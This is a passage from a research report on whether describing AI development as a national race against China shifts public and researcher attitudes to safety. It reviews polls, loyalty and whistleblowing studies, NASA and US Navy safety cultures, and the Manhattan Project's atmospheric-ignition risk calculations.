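bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, tested whether Americans would give up civil liberties when they read about a threat from China. In October 2023, 3,281 US adults read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War. The text described China's military expansion, its spying and its ability to attack American power grids. It came from a think tank, and bin Oslan randomly varied whether he called the think tank non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. Participants then answered six questions on seven-point scales, for example about inspecting social media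 content or letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on matters of national security.

The label made no significant difference overall, and no average moved by more than 0.13 points. When bin Oslan split the sample by party, the results were mixed and didn't support his prediction that people would give up more liberty when the warning came from their own party.

Every participant read about the threat from China, so the experiment can't show whether the threat itself raised support for inspecting social media, which averaged 4.7 out of 7. The experiment tested how much the messenger matters, and bin Oslan suggests that a think tank may be too weak a messenger compared with a president.

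He also summarizes several related experiments. Myrick (2021) and Yeung and Xu (2025) found that reading about a foreign threat neither united Americans across party lines nor divided them further. Schwartz and Tierney (2025) varied how vividly they described threats and found that vividness alone didn't sway people. These experiments studied polarization and the use of force rather than AI, so they are only loosely relevant. Still, together with Zhang and Dafoe's results, they suggest that reading a paragraph about China rarely does much to change the views of American adults who have been hearing about China for years.

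Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Participants compared policies whose features were combined at random, so their choices showed which features mattered to them. The features included whether rules put innovation or safety first and whether they were national or international. Because the experiment varied the policies but not the description of the AI race, it can't show a framing effect. But in the accompanying survey, general support for regulating AI was highest in the United Kingdom and the two supposed racers, China and the United States.

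### Polls that set safety against the race

The many polls of Americans about AI and China have very different headline numbers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that Gallup's figure for a similar question was 79%. Most of this gap comes from the answer options, since another 34% of Pew's respondents chose "somewhat important", which brings Pew's total to 77%. RAND's 72% likewise includes everyone who rated leadership at 6 or above.

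Adding an answer option can change a poll's results. American Compass, a think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans in May 2026 how important it was to win the AI race. One possible answer was that AI is not a race and that "everyone benefits from technological progress". A quarter of respondents chose it, and only about half called winning very or somewhat important. That option is close to shared-human framing. Some people who call leadership important in other polls might reject the idea of a race if those polls offered that answer.

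These questions don't measure what people would give up for a lead, but Gallup also asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. Vigers and Lall report that 80% said yes, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Since 79% wanted the United States to have the most advanced AI, at least 59% of adults must hold both views.

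Gallup asked only about a slower pace, which might not hurt the country if it is well ahead. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research named China as the rival, asking 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that most chose stricter rules, and that even among Republicans more people favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, most voters had also told the firm that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

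A Politico poll from September 2026 is the main counter-example. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes its finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Some may fear a Chinese lead enough to risk extinction, which would be high enmity in the models' terms. Others may think that slowing down wouldn't help because China would build the dangerous system anyway. The poll doesn't distinguish between these groups, and a "real possibility" could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another.

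Support for safety measures does seem to shrink as poll questions make more explicit what the country might lose by adopting them. It was 86% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked about independent safety standards for AI companies, and 80% when Gallup mentioned slower development. Support fell to a smaller majority when Change Research mentioned losing the lead to China, and to about half in the Politico poll. This pattern would fit a real framing effect, but the pollsters questioned different people at different times about different policies, so it is much weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

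Poll sponsors also affect results, mostly through the wording they choose. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates more caution in AI development, found in June 2024 that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A respondent could therefore choose caution for purely national reasons.

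In the institute's June 2026 survey, which it published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. The 78% came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation at all. The survey also shows how much an alternative can matter. When the other choice was to allow local data centres with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban them. When the other choice included safety rules, support for the same ban dropped to 38%. A 19-point change is far bigger than anything in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, and the pollsters produced it by changing the options without trying to persuade anyone. (The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which makes the exact percentages less reliable.)

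Creative workers also have an interest in AI rules, and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes musicians and writers, commissioned the poll described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). But sympathetic sponsors don't fully explain the preference for safety. Gallup's result was among the most lopsided, and its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works to keep the United States ahead in technology.

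The Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which also had no obvious stake, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control but differed over international competition, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

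The polls show fairly clearly that Americans can value national leadership and still prefer safety rules. They provide much less evidence about how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept, because none of these questions measures that risk numerically.

### Why researchers might respond differently

Demographics give conflicting indications of whether AI researchers care more or less about the AI race than the American public does. In Pew's survey, 26% of adults under 30 thought US leadership in AI was extremely or very important, against 56% of those aged 65 or over. If AI researchers are mostly young, this suggests they would care less about the race. But men and university graduates cared more than other people (50% in both groups), and both groups are common in AI research.

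The evidence on knowledge of AI is just as ambiguous. RAND found that people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more were more supportive of regulation. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, support for developing AI was about 0.3 standard deviations higher among people with programming experience than among others. Only 195 of the 2,000 participants had a degree in computer science or engineering, or about 50 per message, which is far too few to show whether the messages affected them differently. Most of those graduates presumably weren't AI researchers.

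Members of the public also have vaguer beliefs about the race than researchers do. A third of Pew's respondents weren't sure whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, and those who thought China was ahead outnumbered those who thought the United States was by three to one. A message about Chinese progress could easily inform or alarm such people. Researchers who read Chinese laboratories' papers and try their models already have a view of the gap, and one paragraph probably won't change it. That would make them harder to influence through their beliefs about the rival, but it is little evidence of whether repeated talk of a national mission could change their values.

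Researchers also have more to lose from a pause than voters, who give up nothing by saying they support stricter rules. A pause could take away a researcher's income, status or a project they have worked on for years. Talk of a rival could therefore appeal to researchers more, because they could use it to justify continuing. But they would be responsible if the project went wrong, which could make them more careful than voters.

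Professional pressure also complicates surveys of AI researchers. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals about China and ran a survey experiment on nearly 500. Opinions varied, but many participants described "groupthink" or "hawkflation" (a drift towards tougher positions) in their field, and roughly a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If AI companies or government programmes have similar norms, staff might express more enthusiasm for the race than they feel. In a company that prides itself on safety, they might express less. Either way, researchers' answers would be hard to interpret if their employer could read them.

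### How large a direct test would have to be

An experimenter could use the direct test outlined earlier to find out whether describing the same project to researchers as a national mission, rather than a shared human undertaking, reduces their support for a pause.

If 50% of the shared-human group would support a pause and national-mission framing lowers this to 40%, how many people does the experiment need? The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size with support levels *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per group is approximately

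*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

To detect a difference between 50% in one group and 40% in the other, a study would need about 385 researchers per group, or 770 in total. The calculation is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, where 7.85 comes from the chosen false-positive and false-negative rates. Getting that many researchers to answer is the bigger difficulty. A University College London survey of AI researchers had a usable response rate of 4.3%, and at that rate 770 answers would take about 18,000 invitations.

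| Support for a pause in the two groups | Researchers per group | Invitations for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 91 | about 4,200 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | about 18,000 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,562 | about 73,000 |

Detecting a smaller effect requires far more participants. To detect an effect as small as the three-point change in agreement in Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk group, the experiment would need about 3,700 people per group and some 170,000 invitations, which is infeasible for a specialized profession. Adding a control group with no framing to the test for a ten-point effect would raise the number of invitations from 18,000 to about 27,000. Cerny and Truex surveyed nearly 500 professionals about a sensitive rivalry, which shows that such surveys are feasible, but two groups of 250 could reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more.

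Asking researchers for their views some weeks before they read either description would help a lot. If the earlier answers correlated at 0.7 with the later ones, the experimenter could use them to remove about half of the variation between people, and roughly 9,000 invitations would be enough. The gap matters because people who have just stated a position tend to stick to it. Cooperation from employers might also help by raising the response rate, if staff trusted the experimenter to keep their answers from management.

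The same 770 people could also help to separate values from beliefs. Half of each group would read that the rival is close behind, and half that it is far behind. Comparing these halves would show how much the believed gap matters, and comparing the two descriptions would show the effect of framing when the stated gap is the same. Participants might still infer things a description doesn't say, for example that a named rival is reckless, so they should also estimate how likely the rival is to continue and how likely its system is to cause a catastrophe. If the national description changed the highest risk they would accept but not these estimates, the most plausible explanation would be a change in values.

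Random assignment would make the comparison fair among the people who answered, but the experimenter would still not know how the other 96% would have reacted. Researchers who ignore surveys about AI risk may well be less worried about it. A finding of no effect would rule out only a sizeable effect from a single text, whereas the worry about national-mission framing is mostly about what researchers hear from their employers and governments for years.

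## What research on mission-driven organizations shows about risk and silence

Economists and psychologists have studied how devotion to an employer, a party or a country affects what people do. No published study appears to apply this work to AI company staff, even in 2025 or 2026, so any conclusions about AI researchers are extrapolated from other jobs.

### Working harder for a cause

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organizations whose workers care about the purpose of their work. Its examples include researchers who want to advance knowledge and soldiers who want to defend their country, and an AI researcher on a national mission may want to do both.

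In the model, a worker's effort *e* is the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs the worker *e*²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus *b* from the employer, plus satisfaction *θ* if they believe in the mission. The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*. The employer values success at *π* and wants to pay no more than necessary. If *π* is larger than *θ* and the worker doesn't have a very attractive offer elsewhere, the employer's best choice of bonus is (*π* − *θ*)/2, which makes effort (*π* + *θ*)/2.

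If *π* is 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the mission (*θ* = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A believer with *θ* = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 but succeeds 40% of the time. Employers therefore have a financial reason to promote a mission whether or not they believe in it.

Besley and Ghatak also show that when workers can move freely, they end up with employers who share their mission. This selection effect makes organizations harder to change. In the example, the employer's payoff is (*π* + *θ*)²/4, minus a fixed wage. Suppose a reform would raise *π* from 0.6 to 0.65 but halve *θ*, the believer's satisfaction, to 0.1. The payoff before wages would fall from 0.16 to 0.14, so the employer would be better off without the reform. At an AI company, slower pacing could be such a reform if the staff joined to beat a rival country, and shorter testing could be one if they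 joined to make AI safe.

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, measured the effect of a mission on effort without this selection. They asked 207 college students about their politics, then weeks later, shortly before the 2012 US presidential election, randomly assigned them to stuff and address letters for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Students assigned to the campaign they favored completed an average of 15.6 letters in 15 minutes, 72% more than the average of 9.1 for students assigned to the other campaign.

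Much of the gap in output between matched students, who wrote for the candidate they supported, and mismatched students, who wrote for the other one, came from the mismatched students' reluctance. Compared with students who cared little about either candidate, committed supporters produced about a quarter more for their own side and 43% less for the other. When pay was a flat $20, roughly 45% of the mismatched students completed no letters. Adding 50 cents or a dollar per letter raised output by 86% among mismatched students but by only 13% among matched students.

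If AI researchers behave similarly, a national mission would make believers somewhat more productive, while sceptics might work less hard, though high pay could overcome much of their reluctance. The effect on safety is unclear, because stuffing letters isn't dangerous and a devoted researcher could put the extra effort into testing a model as easily as into making it more capable.

### Doing wrong for the organization

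Umphress and Bingham (2011) coined the term "unethical pro-organizational behavior" for unethical acts that employees commit to help their organization or its members. BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* gives lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents as examples. Umphress and Bingham proposed that employees who identify strongly with an employer can come to overlook the moral side of such acts.

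In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) used two field studies to test whether employees who identified more strongly with their employer would do more wrong on its behalf. They expected so, but according to BYU, strong identification went with more wrongdoing only among employees who also felt that they should repay an employer's good treatment. The researchers suggest that these employees may have expected a reward later.

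Later reviewers found a weak link between identifying with an organization and behaving unethically on its behalf. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.19. Identification would account for less than 4% of the variation in this behavior. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, also found a positive link, using 67 samples. In their data, people who considered being moral an important part of their identity did less of it.

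Self-interest seems to matter more than devotion when people act unethically to benefit their employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) reports that such behavior has an average correlation of 0.33 with self-interested traits and motives, against 0.09 with motives such as wanting to help the employer. This fits the possibility that some AI researchers use the national mission as a respectable excuse for self-interest.

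Pressure can also lead to wrongdoing without devotion. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* (2026), which covers 410 studies and 140,808 people, separates what attracts employees to an organization from what puts them under stress. Both are associated with more wrongdoing, attraction mainly through identification with the organization and stress mainly through moral disengagement, the habit of talking oneself out of moral objections. An AI company in a race could produce both, and its staff might cut corners because of deadlines even if they didn't care about the country.

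Most of this research relies on what employees say about their own conduct. It also can't establish that identifying with a company leads people to lie for it, because someone who has lied for a company may identify with it more afterwards. The research is more relevant to disclosure than to risk tolerance, because a researcher who openly argues for taking a 10% risk of catastrophe isn't deceiving anyone.

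### Feeling at one with a group

*Identity Fusion* (Buhrmester and Swann, 2016) describes a stronger attachment to a group than ordinary identification. A person whose identity has fused with a group feels a visceral "oneness" with it but keeps a strong sense of being an individual. *When group membership gets personal* (Swann et al., 2012) sets out the theory and distinguishes fusion with people one knows, such as a work team, from fusion with a large group of mostly strangers, such as a nation. An AI researcher could experience either kind of fusion, or both.

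Researchers often measure identity fusion by showing people pairs of circles, one for the self and one for the group, and asking which degree of overlap fits them. They then ask, for example, whether the person would fight or die for the group. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants and found a strong link on average between fusion and extreme answers, though its size varied greatly between studies. Fusion predicted these answers better than ordinary identification did, but this advantage may hold only in published studies. The report of this weakness is more convincing because some of the reviewers had helped to develop the theory.

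Fusion is also persistent. Varmann and colleagues describe research on how people in Spain felt about their country after three damaging events, including a corruption scandal in the royal family. Average fusion fell, but the people who had been most fused before tended to remain so and were still willing to fight and die for the country. A researcher who has fused with a nation might likewise stay committed to its AI project after learning something alarming about it.

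However, someone can be willing to die for a group without being willing to risk the group itself, and an AI catastrophe would kill the fused person's compatriots too. Someone who strongly wants to protect them could be the first to demand a pause, or could accept a large risk to save them from foreign domination, depending on which danger seems greater. The fusion studies don't show which response is more likely.

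People can also fuse with groups other than their own nation. Varmann and colleagues mention foreign volunteers who fought alongside the Kurds and were more fused with them than with their own ethnic groups. Perhaps some researchers feel that way about humanity, or about the small AI safety community.

### Loyalty and silence

Reporting a colleague's wrongdoing can be fair to outsiders but disloyal to the colleague. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, tested whether thinking about fairness or loyalty changes people's decisions to report. They randomly assigned 142 online workers to write three short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Participants then read about seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated how likely they would be to report each one (1 = very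 unlikely, 7 = very likely).

| Who committed the offence | After writing about fairness | After writing about loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| Close friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 |

The overall averages were 4.98 and 4.47. A repeat with 151 people found a smaller gap, with averages of 4.67 and 4.30. In another experiment, 157 workers saw a previous worker's careless typing and could recommend blocking that person from future jobs. Those who had written about fairness had an average reporting score of 4.36, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. No group wrote about a neutral subject, so Waytz and colleagues can't tell whether the fairness essays encouraged reporting or the loyalty essays discouraged it.

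The essays made almost no difference when the person to be reported was a stranger. AI researchers know their teammates but not most of their compatriots, so if national-mission framing keeps researchers quiet, it may do so mainly by making their teams closer.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) found the same trade-off in the US government. The study used a survey of 42,020 federal employees, 3,770 of whom had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. It compared the 1,764 who had reported the activity to someone who could act with the 1,312 who had not reported it. Most of the rest were left out because they had told only friends, family or co-workers, or hadn't said whom they told. Employees who cared more about fair treatment of people outside the organization were more likely to report, while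 those who cared more about loyalty to it were less likely to. Public servants are probably more devoted to their country than most workers, yet more than half of those compared had reported what they saw.

Devoted members may also treat a hidden fault differently from a public one. In four studies, Ashokkumar et al. (2019) had supporters of a US political party read about an immoral act by a fellow member. Participants wanted the party to denounce the person openly when outsiders already knew about the act, but were reluctant to report it publicly when outsiders didn't know. Both reactions were stronger among people who felt responsible for the party, either because they had fused with it or because the experimenters had put them in a position of responsibility. The same staff could therefore demand action after a public AI accident and keep quiet about a failed test. If a national project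 classified its results, more faults would be hidden from outsiders, and staff would have more occasions to stay silent.

Whether people report wrongdoing also depends on who is responsible. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which people in close-knit groups were less likely to report a fellow member but more likely to report an outsider, because they expected the group to support them. By that logic, staff at a close-knit American developer might expose a Chinese company's carelessness more readily than their own company's.

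However, *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a review of 40 studies, reports that employees who identify more with their organization speak up more inside it. A devoted researcher might argue hard in a meeting for a delay but never mention the danger to a journalist or regulator. The effect of the argument would then depend on whether managers listen.

Waytz and colleagues suggest that organizations could encourage reporting by presenting it as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) likewise describe whistleblowing as a choice between loyalties, and argue that drawing attention to the wider groups people belong to may remove some barriers to it. Shared-human framing draws attention to humanity as a whole, so it could plausibly make AI researchers more willing to disclose dangers. But a nation is also a wider group than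 a company, so an American researcher who puts the country first might report an employer's poor security to the government and still oppose making it public.

### How NASA learned to live with known faults

Organizations can also come to accept a danger without anyone doing wrong on purpose. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA.

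Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They studied the damage, judged the safety margin sufficient, and kept flying. When they found worse damage after later flights, they did the same and accepted a little more. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

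On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A booster seal failed the next morning, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argued that years of working under pressure had already changed what everybody considered normal, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule.

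Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers meant it, they believed there was hardly any risk, rather than being unusually willing to tolerate it. The same thing could happen at an AI company whose models keep misbehaving in tests without causing a disaster. Researchers there might name the same maximum acceptable risk as five years earlier, yet accept far more danger because they no longer recognized it.

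The Columbia accident followed a similar course. NASA's design rules didn't allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam insulation came off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which investigators had images. Because those shuttles had survived, managers came to regard the foam as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't get them. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

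The Challenger and Columbia accidents both followed strong schedule pressure. NASA had set a goal of 24 shuttle flights a year but managed only nine in 1985. Before Columbia's last flight, managers were working towards a deadline of 19 February 2004 for a major part of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it.

Patriotic purpose is a much weaker explanation. By 2003 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was a partner in the space station. The board traced some of NASA's overconfidence to its success in the race to the Moon, but it also listed the lack of an agreed national vision for human space flight among the causes of the accident. Without a Cold War rival, NASA had found it harder to get funding and had promised more than it could safely deliver.

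The Moon race produced both haste and care. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. NASA then spent about 20 months redesigning the capsule before flying a crew again, despite its race with the Soviet Union and President Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline.

### How the US Navy kept submarines and carriers safe

The US Navy has an equally strong national mission and, in some of its most dangerous work, a much better safety record. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it surface after flooding. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since then: Scorpion, in 1968, which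 it had never certified under SUBSAFE.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson explains how SUBSAFE divides authority. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a separate group of engineers decides which designs are acceptable, and a third group checks compliance. A manager in a hurry can choose only among options the engineers have approved. Auditors also want physical or documentary proof that each critical part meets the requirements, and don't accept an engineer's confidence as a substitute.

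Aircraft carriers rely more on people who can stop the work at once. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied flight operations at sea in the 1980s, reported that even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt them on seeing a danger. In a story that organizational researchers often retell, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The Navy sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land, and the next day the ship held a ceremony to commend him for admitting his mistake.

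In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. By the mid-1990s they were losing fewer than 50 a year, and the accident rate per flying hour had fallen by more than 90%. Better aircraft and ship designs account for part of this improvement. Still, most of it took place during the Cold War, so the Navy became much more careful without giving up its national mission.

These cases probably make military organizations look more reliable than they usually are, because researchers chose to study carriers for their unusual reliability. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of close calls with nuclear weapons in another part of the US military. He argued that strong loyalty and secrecy could lead such organizations to dismiss outside experts and sometimes cover up safety problems, and so learn less from their mistakes.

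The Columbia board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, and saw the independence of safety staff as the main difference. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, while the Navy's technical authorities didn't answer to the managers responsible for meeting deadlines. The board recommended that NASA create a similar authority with its own budget.

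The Navy also had accidents that were clearly failures. The loss of the submarine Thresher immediately discredited the Navy's old way of working, whereas each safe return of a shuttle with a damaged O-ring seemed to show that the damage didn't matter.

### How far AI researchers resemble these people

The best-supported explanations for how a race increases risk are schedule pressure and repeated near misses, and neither depends on patriotism. Research on loyalty suggests that national-mission framing is more likely to discourage researchers from disclosing problems to outsiders than to increase the risk they would openly defend. Devotion to the mission could make them more careful where it leads them to raise concerns internally and managers have to respond.

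The participants in most of the experiments were quite unlike AI researchers. They stuffed envelopes, judged imaginary thieves or read about politicians, usually for small payments. They had no special knowledge of the danger and almost nothing to lose. AI researchers can judge some of the risks themselves and may lose a large income if they object. But many could find another job quickly, which makes leaving easier for them than for a sailor or most civil servants, and some have resigned over safety.

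NASA's engineers are a closer match to AI researchers, because they were experts interpreting ambiguous evidence under a deadline for managers who wanted to continue. Wartime atomic scientists are closer still, since they feared a rival and were building something whose dangers nobody had seen. But NASA's engineers had written design rules that O-ring damage and falling foam clearly broke. AI developers often set their own safety thresholds and can revise them as their models improve, so a similar drift in standards would be harder to notice.

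AI developers could copy the Navy's independent inspectors and its rule that anyone can stop the work. But they can't safely wait for a disaster like the loss of the submarine Thresher before doing so, because the worst kind of AI catastrophe might leave nobody to redesign the system.

A survey of AI staff could test some of this fairly cheaply. Staff would answer standard questions about how strongly they identify with their team, company, country and humanity, then read about a dangerous test result at their own company. Half would read that the result had already leaked, and half that only staff knew about it. If those who identified most with their country were the least willing to disclose the hidden result but as willing as others to delay the release, national loyalty would probably be affecting their openness more than their tolerance for risk.

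## What atomic scientists accepted and refused under a national mission

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, combined a national mission, a hated rival and the possibility of human extinction. Its scientists argued about these in memos, petitions and an opinion poll. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first bomb test, so the record also shows what they did once the original rival was defeated. But many of the most quoted remarks come from memoirs and interviews decades later, and such remarks often differ from what people wrote at the time.

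### Racing a rival they couldn't see

In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the memorandum that started the British bomb programme. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes their argument that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with the same weapon. Frisch later said he carried on because some German scientists had probably had the same idea. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

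Both men were describing a belief about the rival. Germany had in fact decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and its physicists never got a reactor running.

Ignorance about Germany also led some American scientists to work on a second weapon. In 1943 they feared that Germany might already have a reactor and use its radioactive products to poison Allied food, so they began working out how to make such a poison themselves. That May, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised the physicist Enrico Fermi in a letter not to go ahead unless they could poison enough food to kill half a million people. According to Ord, the research stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such a poisoning.

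Fear of Germany led physicists to publish less before any government demanded secrecy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. The Germans mismeasured graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, so Szilard's caution probably slowed them down.

### Would a bomb set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to judge whether a bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

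Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, quickly calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski later did more careful calculations, and he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain its main steps:

1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a typical chemical reaction between two atoms. Nobody had measured how often such fusions happen, so the physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei, which turned out to be too high.
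2. The fragments heat the nuclei around them, which pass some of their energy on to electrons.
3. The electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so their energy escapes.
4. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

The physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the safety factor. The reaction could spread if this ratio fell below 1. The ratio fell as the air got hotter, but its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

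Even so, the 1946 report ended with a recommendation for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge, another of the bomb programme's laboratories, made the missing measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, recalled that for security reasons nobody had directly told his group why the data mattered.

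### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. According to her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the project continued.

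If this is accurate, a senior scientist set a numerical limit on the risk of extinction during a war. The limit of three in a million would have been strict for one person's risk of death, at about a thirtieth of the annual risk that Chauncey Starr later proposed as a ceiling for nuclear power. For the roughly 2.3 billion people alive at the time, it equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting the loss of all future generations.

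The story is probably wrong, at least about the number. No known wartime document contains the figure. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they couldn't explode the air or sea, but he gave no figure. The calculations produced a ratio of energies, which nobody can turn into a probability without guessing how likely the theory was to be wrong. Horgan reports in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

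Bethe's account also became firmer with time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In a March 1946 article, he called public concern about it "very well taken". By the 1970s he was saying that it had always been "simply impossible", and in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". In *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley in 1942, remembered it as a question "only for a few hours".

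Documents from 1945 suggest slightly less certainty. James Conant, who helped run the project from Washington, wrote after the first test that the flash had lasted so long that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had caught fire. That October, Teller told Fermi that a hydrogen bomb couldn't ignite the air, and that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then required extrapolating further from known facts.

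The people who had done the calculations thought the risk was practically zero, so their decision to go ahead is weak evidence of how much risk they would have accepted. The popular version, in which scientists knowingly gambled with the planet to beat Germany, is therefore misleading. Compton's recollection even points the other way, since he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, his enmity was high but below 1.

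The race with Germany did affect how the physicists checked the danger. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Compton and Oppenheimer decided to press ahead because of Germany while others studied the danger. Ord objects that secrecy prevented any outside review and that the physicists had a patriotic reason to want a reassuring answer. He says a separate team should have repeated the analysis, and another should have argued against proceeding.

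He also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which was three times as powerful as Los Alamos had predicted because its scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. That is a good reason to distrust an unreviewed calculation, but a threefold error is small compared with the gap between a few million and 100 billion degrees.

### When Germany stopped being a rival

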